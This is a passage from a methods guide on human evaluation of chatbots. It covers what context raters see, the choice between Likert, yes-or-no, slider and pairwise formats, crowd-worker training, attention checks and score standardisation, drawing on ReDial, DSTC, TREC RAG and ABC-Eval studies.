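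The labels also changed from screen to screen. For relevance, the labels given when no earlier utterances were shown matched those given when seven were shown for 61 percent of responses, while random labels would match for about 50 percent. For usefulness, which had three levels, the match was 15 percent, lower than the third expected from random labels. The workers on each of these screens still agreed with one another moderately well. Good agreement on one screen is therefore no evidence that another screen would have produced the same scores, and scores from studies that showed different amounts of context are hard to compare.

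Showing workers the user's first request gave the best agreement on both questions and added little reading. But Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users themselves, so they could not check whether the labels that workers agreed on were right. The result may also depend on the data, because people in ReDial tend to keep the same preference throughout, whereas a traveller booking a hotel adds dates, a price range and a location as the conversation goes on. The researchers had to replace 15 of GPT-4's summaries because they mentioned too few of the films, and workers complained that the summaries did not convey the user's emotions.

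With only 40 conversations, small differences in kappa mean little, but the effect of showing no context is plausible and easy to avoid. When raters judge appropriateness, the safest choice is to show them the whole conversation up to the response. If it is too long, the researcher should at least keep the turns in which the user states or changes a requirement.

### The user's next turn

Recorded conversations often include the user's reaction to a response. In a separate study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) examined how seeing this reaction affects ratings. They had 84 workers rate 100 ReDial responses on a slider from 0 to 100 for relevance, usefulness, interestingness and the quality of any explanation for the recommendation. One screen showed the user's request and the response. The other also showed the user's next turn.

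The median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56 when workers could see the user's reaction. Without it, they had rated usefulness much like relevance, but seeing it let them distinguish a film that merely fitted the request from one the user actually wanted to see. Their usefulness scores also moved closer to two experts' ratings of user satisfaction, with the correlation rising from 0.55 to 0.66.

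The median relevance score fell from 71 to 65, though the difference in means was not statistically significant. Kappa for relevance fell from 0.70 to 0.57. Some workers gave high relevance scores to films that didn't match the request, because the user had accepted them, and low scores to films that matched it but that the user disliked.

Siro and colleagues argue that seeing the reaction helped workers agree on difficult cases, such as vague or complicated requests. They looked at the half of the responses, about 50, with the most disagreement when workers couldn't see the reaction. When workers could see it, between 18 and 25 of these, depending on the quality being rated, fell in the half with less disagreement. This is weak evidence, because about 25 would have changed halves by chance if disagreement with and without the reaction were completely unrelated.

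The user's next turn can only mislead raters who are judging accuracy. A traveller who hears "It's $14 a day" and replies "Great, thanks!" doesn't know the real price either. When researchers test new chatbots on old conversations, there is also the problem that the recorded user was reacting to the original agent's reply, which may have been quite different from the chatbot's. Raters should see the next turn only if they are judging whether the response helped that particular user.

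The study also shows that it is hard to control what information raters use. Siro and colleagues asked workers which information they had relied on. Many considered the user's request when they rated interestingness, which should have depended on the response alone, so the researchers suggest hiding the request when workers rate such qualities. Some workers looked the films up online. One explained a usefulness score with "The movie seems to be liked by many so it is useful". A worker who rates accuracy might look up the hotel's current parking price, so the instructions should rule out web searches.

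### Why the screen should be published

Zhao and colleagues had workers score responses for appropriateness, aspect accuracy (whether the response gave relevant and useful information on what the user asked) and sentiment accuracy (whether it had the same balance of opinion as the reviews). In the main text, they write that the workers saw the conversation, the relevant review sentences and all the responses, but in the appendix they write that the workers saw the reviews only when scoring sentiment accuracy.

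Whether workers can see the reviews behind a response changes what their scores mean. In one conversation, a traveller asks about the water pressure in the showers at a hotel called Cityroomz. The reviews are all negative, but GPT-2 replied that some guests had found the pressure very good. A worker who could see the reviews would probably mark this down for aspect accuracy, since false information is not very useful, but the reply would look helpful to a worker who couldn't see them.

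Over 240 conversations, GPT-2 averaged 4.54 for aspect accuracy, close to the 4.77 of the human reference responses, but only 3.20 for sentiment accuracy, against their 4.50. If the main text is right, workers checked GPT-2's replies against the reviews and still found them useful. The appendix is probably right, because it is more specific, and in that case the high aspect score shows only that the replies sounded informative. The paper should have made clear which account is correct.

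A picture of each rating screen would settle what the raters saw. Zhao and colleagues print only the screen for sentiment accuracy and describe the other two as similar, which doesn't resolve the detail in doubt. Kim and colleagues print both of their screens in their DSTC9 report. Anyone who publishes ratings should print every screen with a complete item on it, and state whether raters saw one response at a time or several.

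### Choosing a screen

The main options differ in what they isolate and in what else can affect the score.

| What the rater sees | What the score isolates | What leaks in | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | Fluency | Guesses about the question | Very little reading, but says nothing about fit or accuracy |
| Response and conversation | Appropriateness | The rater's own knowledge of the facts | Reading the conversation |
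| Response and document | Agreement with the document | Guesses about what "it" or "they" refers to | Reading the document, and rewriting short replies as full sentences |
| Response, conversation and document | Accuracy, including that of short replies | Whether the response answers the question | Reading both texts, and training raters to ignore relevance |
| Response and conversation first, then the document | Appropriateness first, then accuracy | The first score may influence the second | A longer task, and software that locks the first answer |

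The DSTC arrangement is a sensible default for a chatbot that answers from short documents, as long as accuracy raters are told to use the conversation only to work out what the response means.

Zhao and colleagues' payments give an idea of how much a document adds to the cost. They paid $0.25 for an appropriateness task and $0.40 for a sentiment accuracy task. The average hourly earnings they report imply that the tasks took about 59 and 97 seconds. Part of the extra time went on labelling the sentiment of each review sentence, so comparing a response with a one-line snippet should add less.

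### When the two questions need separate raters

One person can give both scores if the screen locks the appropriateness score before showing the document and the rater has not already seen that document. If she then rates another chatbot's reply to the same question, she already knows that parking costs $25, so hiding the document no longer helps. When a study compares four chatbots and a human reference response, each question has five replies. If one rater scored all five, she would know the answer for four of her appropriateness scores. The same problem arises when many conversations draw on a few documents, as they would with a single hotel's question list.

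In these cases, different people should answer the two questions. A cheaper alternative is for each rater to finish all the appropriateness ratings before seeing any document. This keeps the documents from influencing the appropriateness scores, but a rater who remembers liking a reply may still rate its accuracy too generously (the halo effect). Separate raters are therefore also better when the conclusion depends on a difference between the two scores, for example that a new version of a chatbot is more accurate but less natural.

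There is little direct evidence on how much using separate raters changes the scores. In a pilot with 13 responses, Siro and colleagues compared workers who rated a response both with and without the user's next turn with workers who saw only one version. Mean relevance and usefulness scores were similar. The workers who saw both versions were faster but gave less varied written reasons, so the main study used separate workers for each version. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it did not involve a document.

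One rater is enough when each conversation has a single response and its own document. It may also be enough when the raters are experts. An anaesthesiologist who rates a chatbot's advice on sedation will notice a dangerous dose with or without a document, so hiding the document achieves little, and a second panel of specialists would be expensive.

On a crowd platform, the same worker may take both the accuracy task and the appropriateness task. A researcher who wants different raters for each has to block anyone who has done one task from taking the other.

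## Choosing the answer format: five points, yes or no, a slider or a comparison

The DSTC contests mostly had raters score responses in whole numbers from 1 to 5, but a researcher could also ask a yes-or-no question, offer a slider from 0 to 100, or show two replies and ask which is better. The choice affects how well raters agree, how long they take and what the results can show. The evidence favours simple verdicts on small pieces of a response for judging accuracy, while one rating of the whole response seems to work at least as well for appropriateness.

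### What a five-point scale assumes

Researchers often call scales from 1 to 5 Likert scales, after the psychologist who introduced them in 1932. Averaging the scores makes sense only if the points are in order, the steps between them are roughly equal and every rater means the same thing by each point. The order is rarely in doubt, but the other two assumptions often fail.

When the steps on a rating scale are unequal in value, averaging the scores can rank the worse chatbot first. Suppose a reply that earns a 5 is worth 100 to the hotel, a 4 is worth 90 because it has only a trivial slip, and a 3 is worth 30 because it misleads the guest. One chatbot's three replies score 4, 4 and 4, and another's score 5, 5 and 3. The second chatbot has the higher mean score (4.33 against 4), but its replies are worth only 77 on average, against 90 for the first. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*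 (2022) shows formally that averaging can reverse a true preference, and notes that nobody can verify whether a rater perceives the steps as equal. It cites a 2019 count in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales assumed equal steps and only one gave a reason.

Researchers have disagreed for nearly a century about whether to average scores like these. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) argues for ordinal regression, a statistical method that uses only the order of the scores. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) reports means and quotes a defender of the practice, who wrote that researchers may use standard methods "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". That is too confident when two means are close. Assuming that the steps between scores are equal also makes real differences harder to detect, according to an analysis cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022),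 and most studies are already too small to detect modest differences. A simple precaution is to publish how often each chatbot received each score, so that readers can see that a mean of 4.33 includes a 3.

Researchers can test whether raters understand the labels in the same way. In *Interpretation of response categories in patient-reported rating scales*, Knutsson, Rydström and colleagues (2010) gave 87 people 21 common labels for frequency, intensity and agreement, and asked them to mark the meaning of each on a 100-millimetre line. A pilot for a chatbot study could do the same with "mostly accurate" and "somewhat accurate". If the marks for the two labels overlap heavily, raters will use them interchangeably.

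### Labels, direction and number of points

Most of the evidence on labelling scale points comes from opinion surveys. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* (Maitland, 2009) describes a comparison of seven-point questions from American election studies. Reliability was 0.719 for scales with every point labelled and 0.506 for scales with only the ends labelled. The two groups contained different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but an analysis of 1,023 survey questions also found that full labelling raised reliability. Full labelling had no significant effect on validity, so it may make raters more consistent without making them more correct.

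DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, found that most studies support labelling every point on the scale, though two found higher reliability with labels only at the ends. Her review also supports asking about the quality directly. "How accurate is the response?" is better than "Do you agree that the response is accurate?" because people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

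People also tend to choose points near the start of a scale, as Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025) explain in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*. Two earlier experiments that they review found this tendency on seven-point scales but not on five-point ones. The numbers used to label the points can also affect how people interpret them. According to research cited in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), people take a negative number to mean the opposite of a quality, and a low positive number to mean its absence. On an accuracy scale, raters might therefore take -2 to mean that a statement is false, and 1 to mean only that it lacks support.

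Researchers don't agree on the best number of points. Of the studies DeCastellarnau reviewed, some support five to seven points, some seven to ten and some eleven, while others find no difference. Very short scales can worsen the ceiling effect. In a patient survey reported in *Designing questionnaires*, 80 percent chose the best of three labelled answers to one question, but 48 percent chose the top of a scale from 0 to 10.

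### Yes-or-no labels for each turn

Two-point scales usually do worse than longer ones in surveys. But a yes-or-no question can be much more specific than "How good is this?", and the answers over many turns add up to a finer measure. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested this idea in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Their method, ABC-Eval, has 16 yes-or-no labels for things a chatbot may do in a turn, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong.

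The study compared four chatbots: Blender-Decode, Blender2, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Students held 100 conversations with each on any topic they liked, averaging 30 turns per conversation. Paid annotators then evaluated the 400 conversations in four ways. They applied the yes-or-no labels to each chatbot turn, rated each turn from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, rated whole conversations on the same qualities, and compared pairs of conversations. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations.

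Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was higher for most of the yes-or-no labels than for most ratings and comparisons. Training may explain part of the difference, because the annotators first practised each yes-or-no task on three conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes.

Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure could distinguish at the 5 percent significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table averages these counts over all the labels or qualities in each format. The time for the yes-or-no format covers the smaller set of labels that the researchers recommended.

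| Format | Pairs distinguished, out of 6 | Median minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels for each turn | 3.31 | 15.2 |
| 1 to 5 for each turn | 3.25 | 19.9 |
| 1 to 5 for the whole conversation | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| Comparison of two conversations | 0.75 | 4.4 |

On average, yes-or-no labels were hardly more sensitive than ratings of each turn, but their advantage varied with the quality being measured. The label for wrong facts distinguished all six pairs, whereas turn ratings of informativeness distinguished four. For relevance, the turn ratings distinguished three pairs, while the labels for irrelevant replies and for ignoring the user distinguished two each.

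The students had rated the overall quality of their own conversations, so Finch and colleagues could test which measures predicted those ratings. Yes-or-no labels for empathy, relevance and consistency were generally better predictors than ratings of the same qualities, and comparisons were the worst. Labels for the use of facts were poor predictors. In casual chat, people may not notice or care about a factual error, so a good overall score is weak evidence of accuracy.

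### Verdicts on each sentence

For answers based on documents, the closest equivalent is a verdict on whether the source supports each sentence. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, uses three labels. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define them as follows:

- Full support: the cited passage supports all the information in the sentence.
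- Partial support: the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- No support: the passage supports no part of the sentence.

The labels are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. Suppose an answer has one sentence with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. The average is 0.75 over the sentences with citations and 0.5 over all three. Comparing the two averages helps show whether a system cites the wrong passages or fails to cite any. In the 2024 evaluation, trained judges assigned 6,742 labels without help from a language model, and 25 percent were "partial support". The judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence, so they could miss support in a later one.

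The middle label is the hardest to apply consistently. For *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators checked 100 claims from two systems against the cited passages. They agreed on 91 claims across four possible verdicts, and on 94 after the researchers merged the verdicts into two. The first annotator chose "partial" 10 times and the second 3 times. The passages supported 78 percent of each system's claims according to the first annotator, but 86 percent of the wiki's and 78 percent of the other system's according to the second. Simple labels do not guarantee agreement. In a TREC follow-up on disagreements, an independent judge's verdicts matched the original judges' little better than chance (a kappa of 0.07), though a low figure would be expected for disputed cases.

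Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, compared ratings of individual sentences with ratings of whole answers. They took 100 patient questions, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer against current medical knowledge, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The physicians used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", but the researchers merged it into three points because finer distinctions, such as between "agree" and "partially agree", added inconsistency without useful information.

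Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. The gain for correctness may be somewhat inflated, because nearly all the sentences were correct and the statistic (Randolph's kappa) doesn't adjust for one label being very common. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a physician can check a dose in one sentence but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether that sentence is relevant. Finch and colleagues' results for facts and relevance are consistent with this pattern.

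The format also changed the scores of the physicians' own answers. Their correctness was 0.78 when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged sentences, whereas GPT-4's was 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook the models' greater length for correctness. Or the physicians' shorter answers may have left something out, which a rater who judges one sentence at a time may overlook. A separate question about omissions would cover this.

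Judging up to six sentences per answer took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Judging only three sentences gave nearly the same results and took about as long as a whole-answer rating. Most replies from a hotel chatbot have only one or two sentences, so judging each sentence would add little work.

### The case for a slider

A slider from 0 to 100 lets a rater record that one reply is slightly better than another when both would get a 4 on a five-point scale. Siro and colleagues used one in their study of users' reactions. But raters may be unable to make such fine distinctions. Someone who gives "It's $25 a day" a 93 today might give it an 88 tomorrow.

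Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) examined this objection by simulation in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. They gave each simulated person a true value, added random error and recorded the result on scales with 2 to 100 points. Then they measured how closely the recorded scores followed the true values. When the error was the same for every scale, adding points helped up to somewhere between five and ten, then made little difference. When the error grew with the number of points, the best scale had seven, five or four points, depending on how fast the error grew.

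The simulation is inconclusive because Sun and colleagues assumed the growth in error instead of measuring it. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which people reported their moods six times a day. Slider scores correlated more strongly with other psychological measures than scores from a seven-point scale did. But someone rating accuracy has fewer distinctions to make, since a reply with two statements can be right or wrong in only a few ways.

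Sliders also have practical problems. People often round to multiples of 5, so many of the 101 points go unused. One study in DeCastellarnau's review found more missing answers and more bias when the marker started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left. Some researchers standardise each rater's slider scores to remove differences in how harshly people score, but this can't restore distinctions that the rater never made. For most chatbot evaluations, five labelled points are easier to explain and probably lose little information.

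### The case for comparing two responses

Raters who compare responses don't need to agree on what a 4 means. Even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, but two raters with different standards can still agree on which reply is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both compared and scored paintings. They agreed more when comparing for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. It is uncertain whether this would hold for judging chatbots' accuracy, where the document gives raters a common standard.

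Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods of evaluating chatbots. They paired BlenderBot3B with three similar models: a version that could give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and one without training on purpose-built conversations. Crowd workers played a character and exchanged six messages each with a chatbot. The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won under each method when workers judged which partner they would prefer for a long conversation. The researchers expected BlenderBot3B to win every pairing, so they took a higher percentage to mean a more sensitive method.

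| Method | Against the version with shorter replies | Against the smaller version | Against the version without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations in which each chatbot talks to itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Yes or no for each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
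| 1 to 5 at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the yes-or-no labels and the 1-to-5 ratings, the researchers drew results at random for each pair of models and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher. No method was best in every case. Comparing replies at each turn worked best when one model often made little sense in context, while final ratings worked slightly better when the models differed only in size. However, final ratings varied most when the researchers split the data into batches. Ratings and yes-or-no labels also depended on the day they were collected, so the researchers collected them for all four models at the same time.

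These results seem to conflict with those of Finch and colleagues, who found comparisons the least sensitive method. But their annotators compared whole conversations, often about different things, while annotators using Smith and colleagues' turn-by-turn method compared two replies to the same message. Tests of document-based chatbots usually have several systems reply to the same turn, so comparisons should work better in those tests than they did for Finch and colleagues.

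Side-by-side comparison also makes differences in length easier to notice. All three comparison methods strongly favoured the model with longer replies. A worker who sees "It's $25 a day" next to "It's $25 a day, and the garage has chargers for electric cars" may choose the longer reply for its extra detail, even if the document doesn't mention chargers.

More fundamentally, the better response in a comparison may still not be good enough to use. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four chatbots to 66 for twelve. Comparisons are therefore most useful as a follow-up for chatbots with similar scores, as in DSTC9.

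### From a vague scale to three questions

Suppose a traveller asks, "Can I bring my dog?" The hotel's entry reads, "Dogs up to 20 kg are welcome. The fee is $30 per stay." The chatbot replies, "Yes, dogs are welcome for $30 a night."

A scale from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate") is vague. Three raters who all understand the entry could give the reply a 4, a 3 and a 2, because the scale has no rule for how many points to take off for the nightly fee and the missing weight limit.

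Written anchors, like those suggested earlier for the parking replies, solve much of this problem, especially if they give raters something to count. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale on which judges scored a document's relevance by how many parts of a long question it covered: one part earned a 2, two or three parts a 3, and four or more a 4.

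Raters could judge accuracy by counting serious faults. A fault is a wrong or unsupported statement, or a missing condition, and it is serious if it could change what the traveller does or pays.

- 5: The response has no faults.
- 4: It has only minor faults.
- 3: The main answer is right, but there is one serious fault.
- 2: The main answer is right, but there are two or more serious faults.
- 1: The main answer is wrong, unsupported or missing.

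The reply about dogs gets a 2, because it describes a one-time fee as a nightly one and leaves out the weight limit. Raters may still disagree about which errors are serious, so the instructions should include examples.

The same standard can also be written as three yes-or-no questions. Does the document support the main answer? Does it support everything else in the response? Is the response free of misleading omissions? The table applies both formats to the chatbot's reply and three alternatives.

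| Reply | Anchored score | Main answer supported? | Everything else supported? | No misleading omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, dogs are welcome for $30 a night." | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, dogs up to 20 kg are welcome for $30 a night." | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Yes, dogs are welcome for $30 per stay." | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sorry, we don't take dogs." | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The two replies that score 3 have different faults, but only the yes-or-no answers show this. A rater using TREC's labels would mark "Yes, dogs are welcome for $30 per stay" as full support, because omissions don't lower the rating.

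However, adding up the yes answers would be a mistake. The refusal to take dogs would get two out of three, more than the chatbot's actual reply, because it contains no other claims that could be wrong. The question about the main answer should therefore come first, and a "no" to it should set the total to zero.

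## Recruiting, instructing and checking crowd workers

Even well-worded questions about a chatbot's reply on hotel parking are useless if the worker doesn't read the hotel's entry. Researchers can't watch crowd workers as they rate, so they have to select workers carefully, teach them with written examples and build checks into the task.

### Students, crowd workers or developers

To test how much the choice of raters matters, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, went back to the 400 conversations from the ABC-Eval study. Four groups judged them with the same instructions on the same website:

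- 46 students who had held the conversations themselves
- 8 other students from the same university, who only read them
- 32 crowd workers with good records on the platform SurgeHQ
- 3 chatbot developers, who had not worked on any of the four chatbots.

The raters scored conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance and grammar, and also compared pairs of conversations. Different groups often scored the same conversation differently, and agreement between groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rarely exceeded 0.5.

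But evaluations are usually done mainly to find out how far apart two chatbots are, and the groups were much closer on this. The researchers expressed each gap as an effect size, which is the difference in mean scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. For the ratings, the effect sizes from students and crowd workers rarely differed by more than 0.2. The comparisons varied more from group to group.

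On seven of the eight qualities, the developers' ratings showed larger gaps between chatbots than any other group's. For grammar, their average effect size was 1.10, against 0.43 for the crowd workers. Developers may notice faults that other people miss, or they may penalise faults that no user would mind. Because there were only three developers, the result could also reflect their personal habits. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what laypeople would think of a chatbot. A chatbot's own team would be an even worse choice, because they might recognise its replies.

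For consistency and informativeness, which have a fairly objective standard, the scores from crowd workers and from students who only read the conversations were closest to each other. This suggests that outsiders are suitable for rating accuracy too. Crowd workers are also easier to find. After several months, the eight students had rated only 228 conversations, while the crowd workers had rated all 400.

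### Qualification and training examples

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of workers. For *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers started from the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, and each pair separately developed guidelines for rating chatbot responses from 1 to 5. The two members of a pair rated 50 responses independently, met for half an hour to settle their disagreements, then repeated the process. Each settled case became a rule for later ones, as in common law, which gives the paper its title.

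Two pairs of researchers rated the same 50 responses repeatedly until their average agreement reached a kappa of 0.7, then moved on to new ones. The other four pairs rated new responses each time and never reached 0.7. At the end, each researcher rated 400 more responses, and each pair wrote a guideline for crowd workers.

The pairs' guidelines differed considerably. One pair scored information content by how specific a response was, and another by its length and factual accuracy. Some pairs judged humanlikeness from the response alone, so a chatbot that repeated the user's words could get a high score. Others took the conversation into account and marked such repetition down. The pairs differed least on appropriateness, because all asked whether the response made sense in the conversation.

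Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) then used the guidelines to rate the same 400 responses. To qualify, a worker had to reach an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a pilot task. The table shows how well workers using the same guideline agreed with one another.

| Guideline | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
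| Pair 2 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pair 3 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Pair 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Pair 5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pair 6 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Workers usually agreed less when they used different guidelines. Among the last four pairs' guidelines, average agreement on humanlikeness was 0.37 between workers with the same guideline and 0.22 between workers with different ones. For appropriateness, the figures were 0.42 and 0.38. Good agreement may therefore mean only that workers learned the rules of their shared guideline.

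Pair 1's guideline described every point on every scale and included three worked examples, and its workers had passed the qualification task, yet they agreed least on all three qualities. A worker can pass a short test partly by luck, so it's risky to assume that qualified workers will keep agreeing. Lee and colleagues didn't let the pairs revise their guidelines after seeing how the workers used them, but a researcher running a real evaluation should revise the guideline after a small pilot.

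One of Pair 1's examples is still a good model. Someone says the floor is falling apart and, when asked how they can tell, replies, "Are you kidding me? Step over here." The chatbot answers, "That's what I was thinking." The guideline gives this answer a 1 for appropriateness and a 5 for humanlikeness, so workers learn to score the two separately. Training for a hotel chatbot should likewise include a smooth reply that gives a false price, and a reply that gives the correct price but then asks a question the traveller has already answered. Workers should score these examples before they see the explanation.

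Testing workers against the researchers' scores makes sense for accuracy, because most of those ratings can be checked against the document. For appropriateness, the same test admits only people who share the researchers' taste, so it would be safer to test whether workers can spot replies that plainly don't fit the conversation.

### Pay and time per item

A pilot also shows how long the work takes, so the researcher can set a fair price. At $15 an hour, a batch of 20 replies that take a minute each, plus five minutes for instructions and practice, should pay $6.25. Researchers can easily forget to count those five minutes, and workers who aren't paid for them have a reason to skip the instructions.

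Actual pay varies widely. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, workers who rated ten conversations at the median speed earned nearly £10 an hour. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, paid $0.99 for holding and rating six conversations, or about $1.50 an hour at an average of 6.7 minutes per conversation. Their results were still very consistent between runs after they removed workers who failed a hidden check.

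### Why a good reply makes a poor check

Many researchers hide "gold" items, for which they already know the right score, among the ordinary ones. Suppose the hidden item is the reply "It's $25 a day", shown with the hotel's entry. It deserves a 5 for accuracy, so a worker who gives everything a 5 without reading will pass. In Ji and colleagues' experience, many workers try this. A false reply would catch them, but not someone who gives everything a 1. A better check requires the worker to score good and bad items differently.

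Ji and colleagues therefore included a chatbot that they had deliberately made worse. They were evaluating ten chatbots, built from five models, each with and without a persona (a few sentences describing an invented personality). Each MTurk worker held six live chats in random order, five with ordinary chatbots and one with the degraded chatbot, and typed at least ten messages in each. After each chat, the worker used a slider from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree") to rate seven statements about the chatbot, for example that it had been interesting or that it had stayed on topic.

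The degraded chatbot ignored the worker's messages and replied with random lines from other conversations. A program also replaced some of the words, for example four words in a line of nine to fifteen. One of its replies was "do you live sports are u skin am in a house."

For each worker, the researchers tested whether the degraded chatbot's ratings were significantly lower than the ordinary chatbots'. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the worker rated both kinds alike. If p was 0.05 or more, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings. A worker who gives every chatbot a 95 therefore fails. The check doesn't require agreement with other people, so a worker can like a chatbot that everyone else dislikes and still pass.

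The researchers ran the evaluation twice with topics that the workers chose, and a third time with topics taken from the chatbots' personas.

| Run | Workers | Passed | Conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 249 | 173 (69.5%) | 1,075 of 1,525 |
| Repeat | 248 | 139 (56.0%) | 838 of 1,480 |
| Set topics | 248 | 171 (69.0%) | 1,030 of 1,450 |

The chatbots' overall scores in the first run and the repeat correlated at 0.969. The check seems to have removed unreliable raters. Among workers who passed, the correlation between two workers' ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7, while workers who failed agreed little better than chance. The workers who failed were slightly slower (7.04 minutes per conversation in the first run, against 6.53), so a minimum time would not have identified them.

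The correlation of 0.969 between the two runs is high partly because the ten chatbots differed greatly in quality. Chatbots with similar scores still changed places, with one moving from sixth to fourth and another falling from eighth to last. When the researchers tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82 percent of the pairs. They compared the runs only after removing the workers who failed the check, so the correlation doesn't show how much the check contributed.

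### Checks for accuracy and appropriateness

Nonsense replies show whether a worker reads the reply, but not whether the worker reads the document. A check on accuracy ratings should use a fluent reply with one fact changed, such as "It's $14 a day" when the document lists $25. The error should be blatant, because even careful workers can miss a mistake that is stated confidently. A check on appropriateness ratings can use a sensible reply from another conversation.

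A significance test also needs enough bad items. Ji and colleagues had seven ratings of the degraded chatbot from each set of chats. Suppose instead that a worker scores ten replies once each, only one of which is a planted bad reply. A worker who scored at random would put it last one time in ten, so an ordinary rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1. If two of the ten replies were bad, a random scorer would put both at the bottom one time in 45, so the p-value could be as low as 0.022.

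The chatbots under test will also make real mistakes, and a worker who correctly gives these a 1 may seem unable to tell good replies from bad. It is better to compare the planted replies with replies the researchers know to be correct.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* used several simpler checks. The researchers included one plainly incoherent conversation in every batch of ten, added two questions that stated which answer to choose, and removed submissions with unrealistic completion times. They excluded only 7 of 124 submissions, but they recruited on Prolific, so this figure is weak evidence of whether their rules were stricter than Ji and colleagues'.

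### Fixing the rules in advance

The researcher should write down the exclusion rules before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they may find reasons to keep excluding workers until their preferred chatbot scores highest. The rules should state how many failed checks lead to exclusion and whether it applies to all of the worker's ratings or only one batch. It also helps to publish the results with and without the excluded workers.

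The budget has to allow for workers whose ratings will be excluded. At the pass rate in Ji and colleagues' repeat, a study that needs 100 usable workers would have to recruit about 180. Excluding a worker's ratings should not automatically mean refusing to pay. Ji and colleagues kept the two decisions separate, which is fairer because an honest worker can fail a statistical test by chance.

### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

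Workers who pass the checks may still differ in how harshly they rate. Ji and colleagues corrected for this by standardising each worker's scores. They subtracted the worker's mean score from each rating and divided the result by the worker's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of +1 means the rating was one standard deviation above that worker's mean.

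In an invented example, a harsh and a lenient rater each score five replies from 0 to 100. The harsh rater gives chatbot A's four replies 50 each and chatbot B's single reply 25. The lenient rater gives A's single reply 95 and B's four replies 70 each. Both rate A 25 points higher than B. The harsh rater's scores average 45 and the lenient rater's average 75, both with a standard deviation of 10.

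| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Mean of all five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original score | 50 (four replies) | 95 (one reply) | 59 |
| B, original score | 25 (one reply) | 70 (four replies) | 61 |
| A, standardised | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| B, standardised | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

In the original scores, B ranks above A only because the lenient rater happened to rate most of B's replies. Standardising the scores puts A ahead, which matches both raters' preference.

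However, the correction is imperfect. Both raters put A 2.5 standard deviations above B, but the final gap is only 1.6. The harsh rater saw mostly good replies, which raised her mean and so lowered the standardised score of each good reply. If she had rated only A and the lenient rater only B, both chatbots would have had a standardised mean of zero, hiding the difference between them. The best remedy is to give every rater the same number of replies from each chatbot, so that severity cancels out even in the original scores.

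This may be why standardising made little difference for Ji and colleagues, who assigned chatbots at random to many workers. The correlation between their two runs was 0.959 even without it. Adjusting for differences in severity can matter much more for reliability estimates. In the 2026 study of film conversations, one such estimate was zero for 17 of 18 qualities because it treated these differences as noise. When the researchers modelled severity separately, the reliability of a single rating was between 0.12 and 0.30.

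Standardised scores also don't show whether a chatbot is good enough to use, because a score of zero is only the average for this set of replies. A researcher who uses them should also publish the means of the original scores.

### Workers who ask a language model

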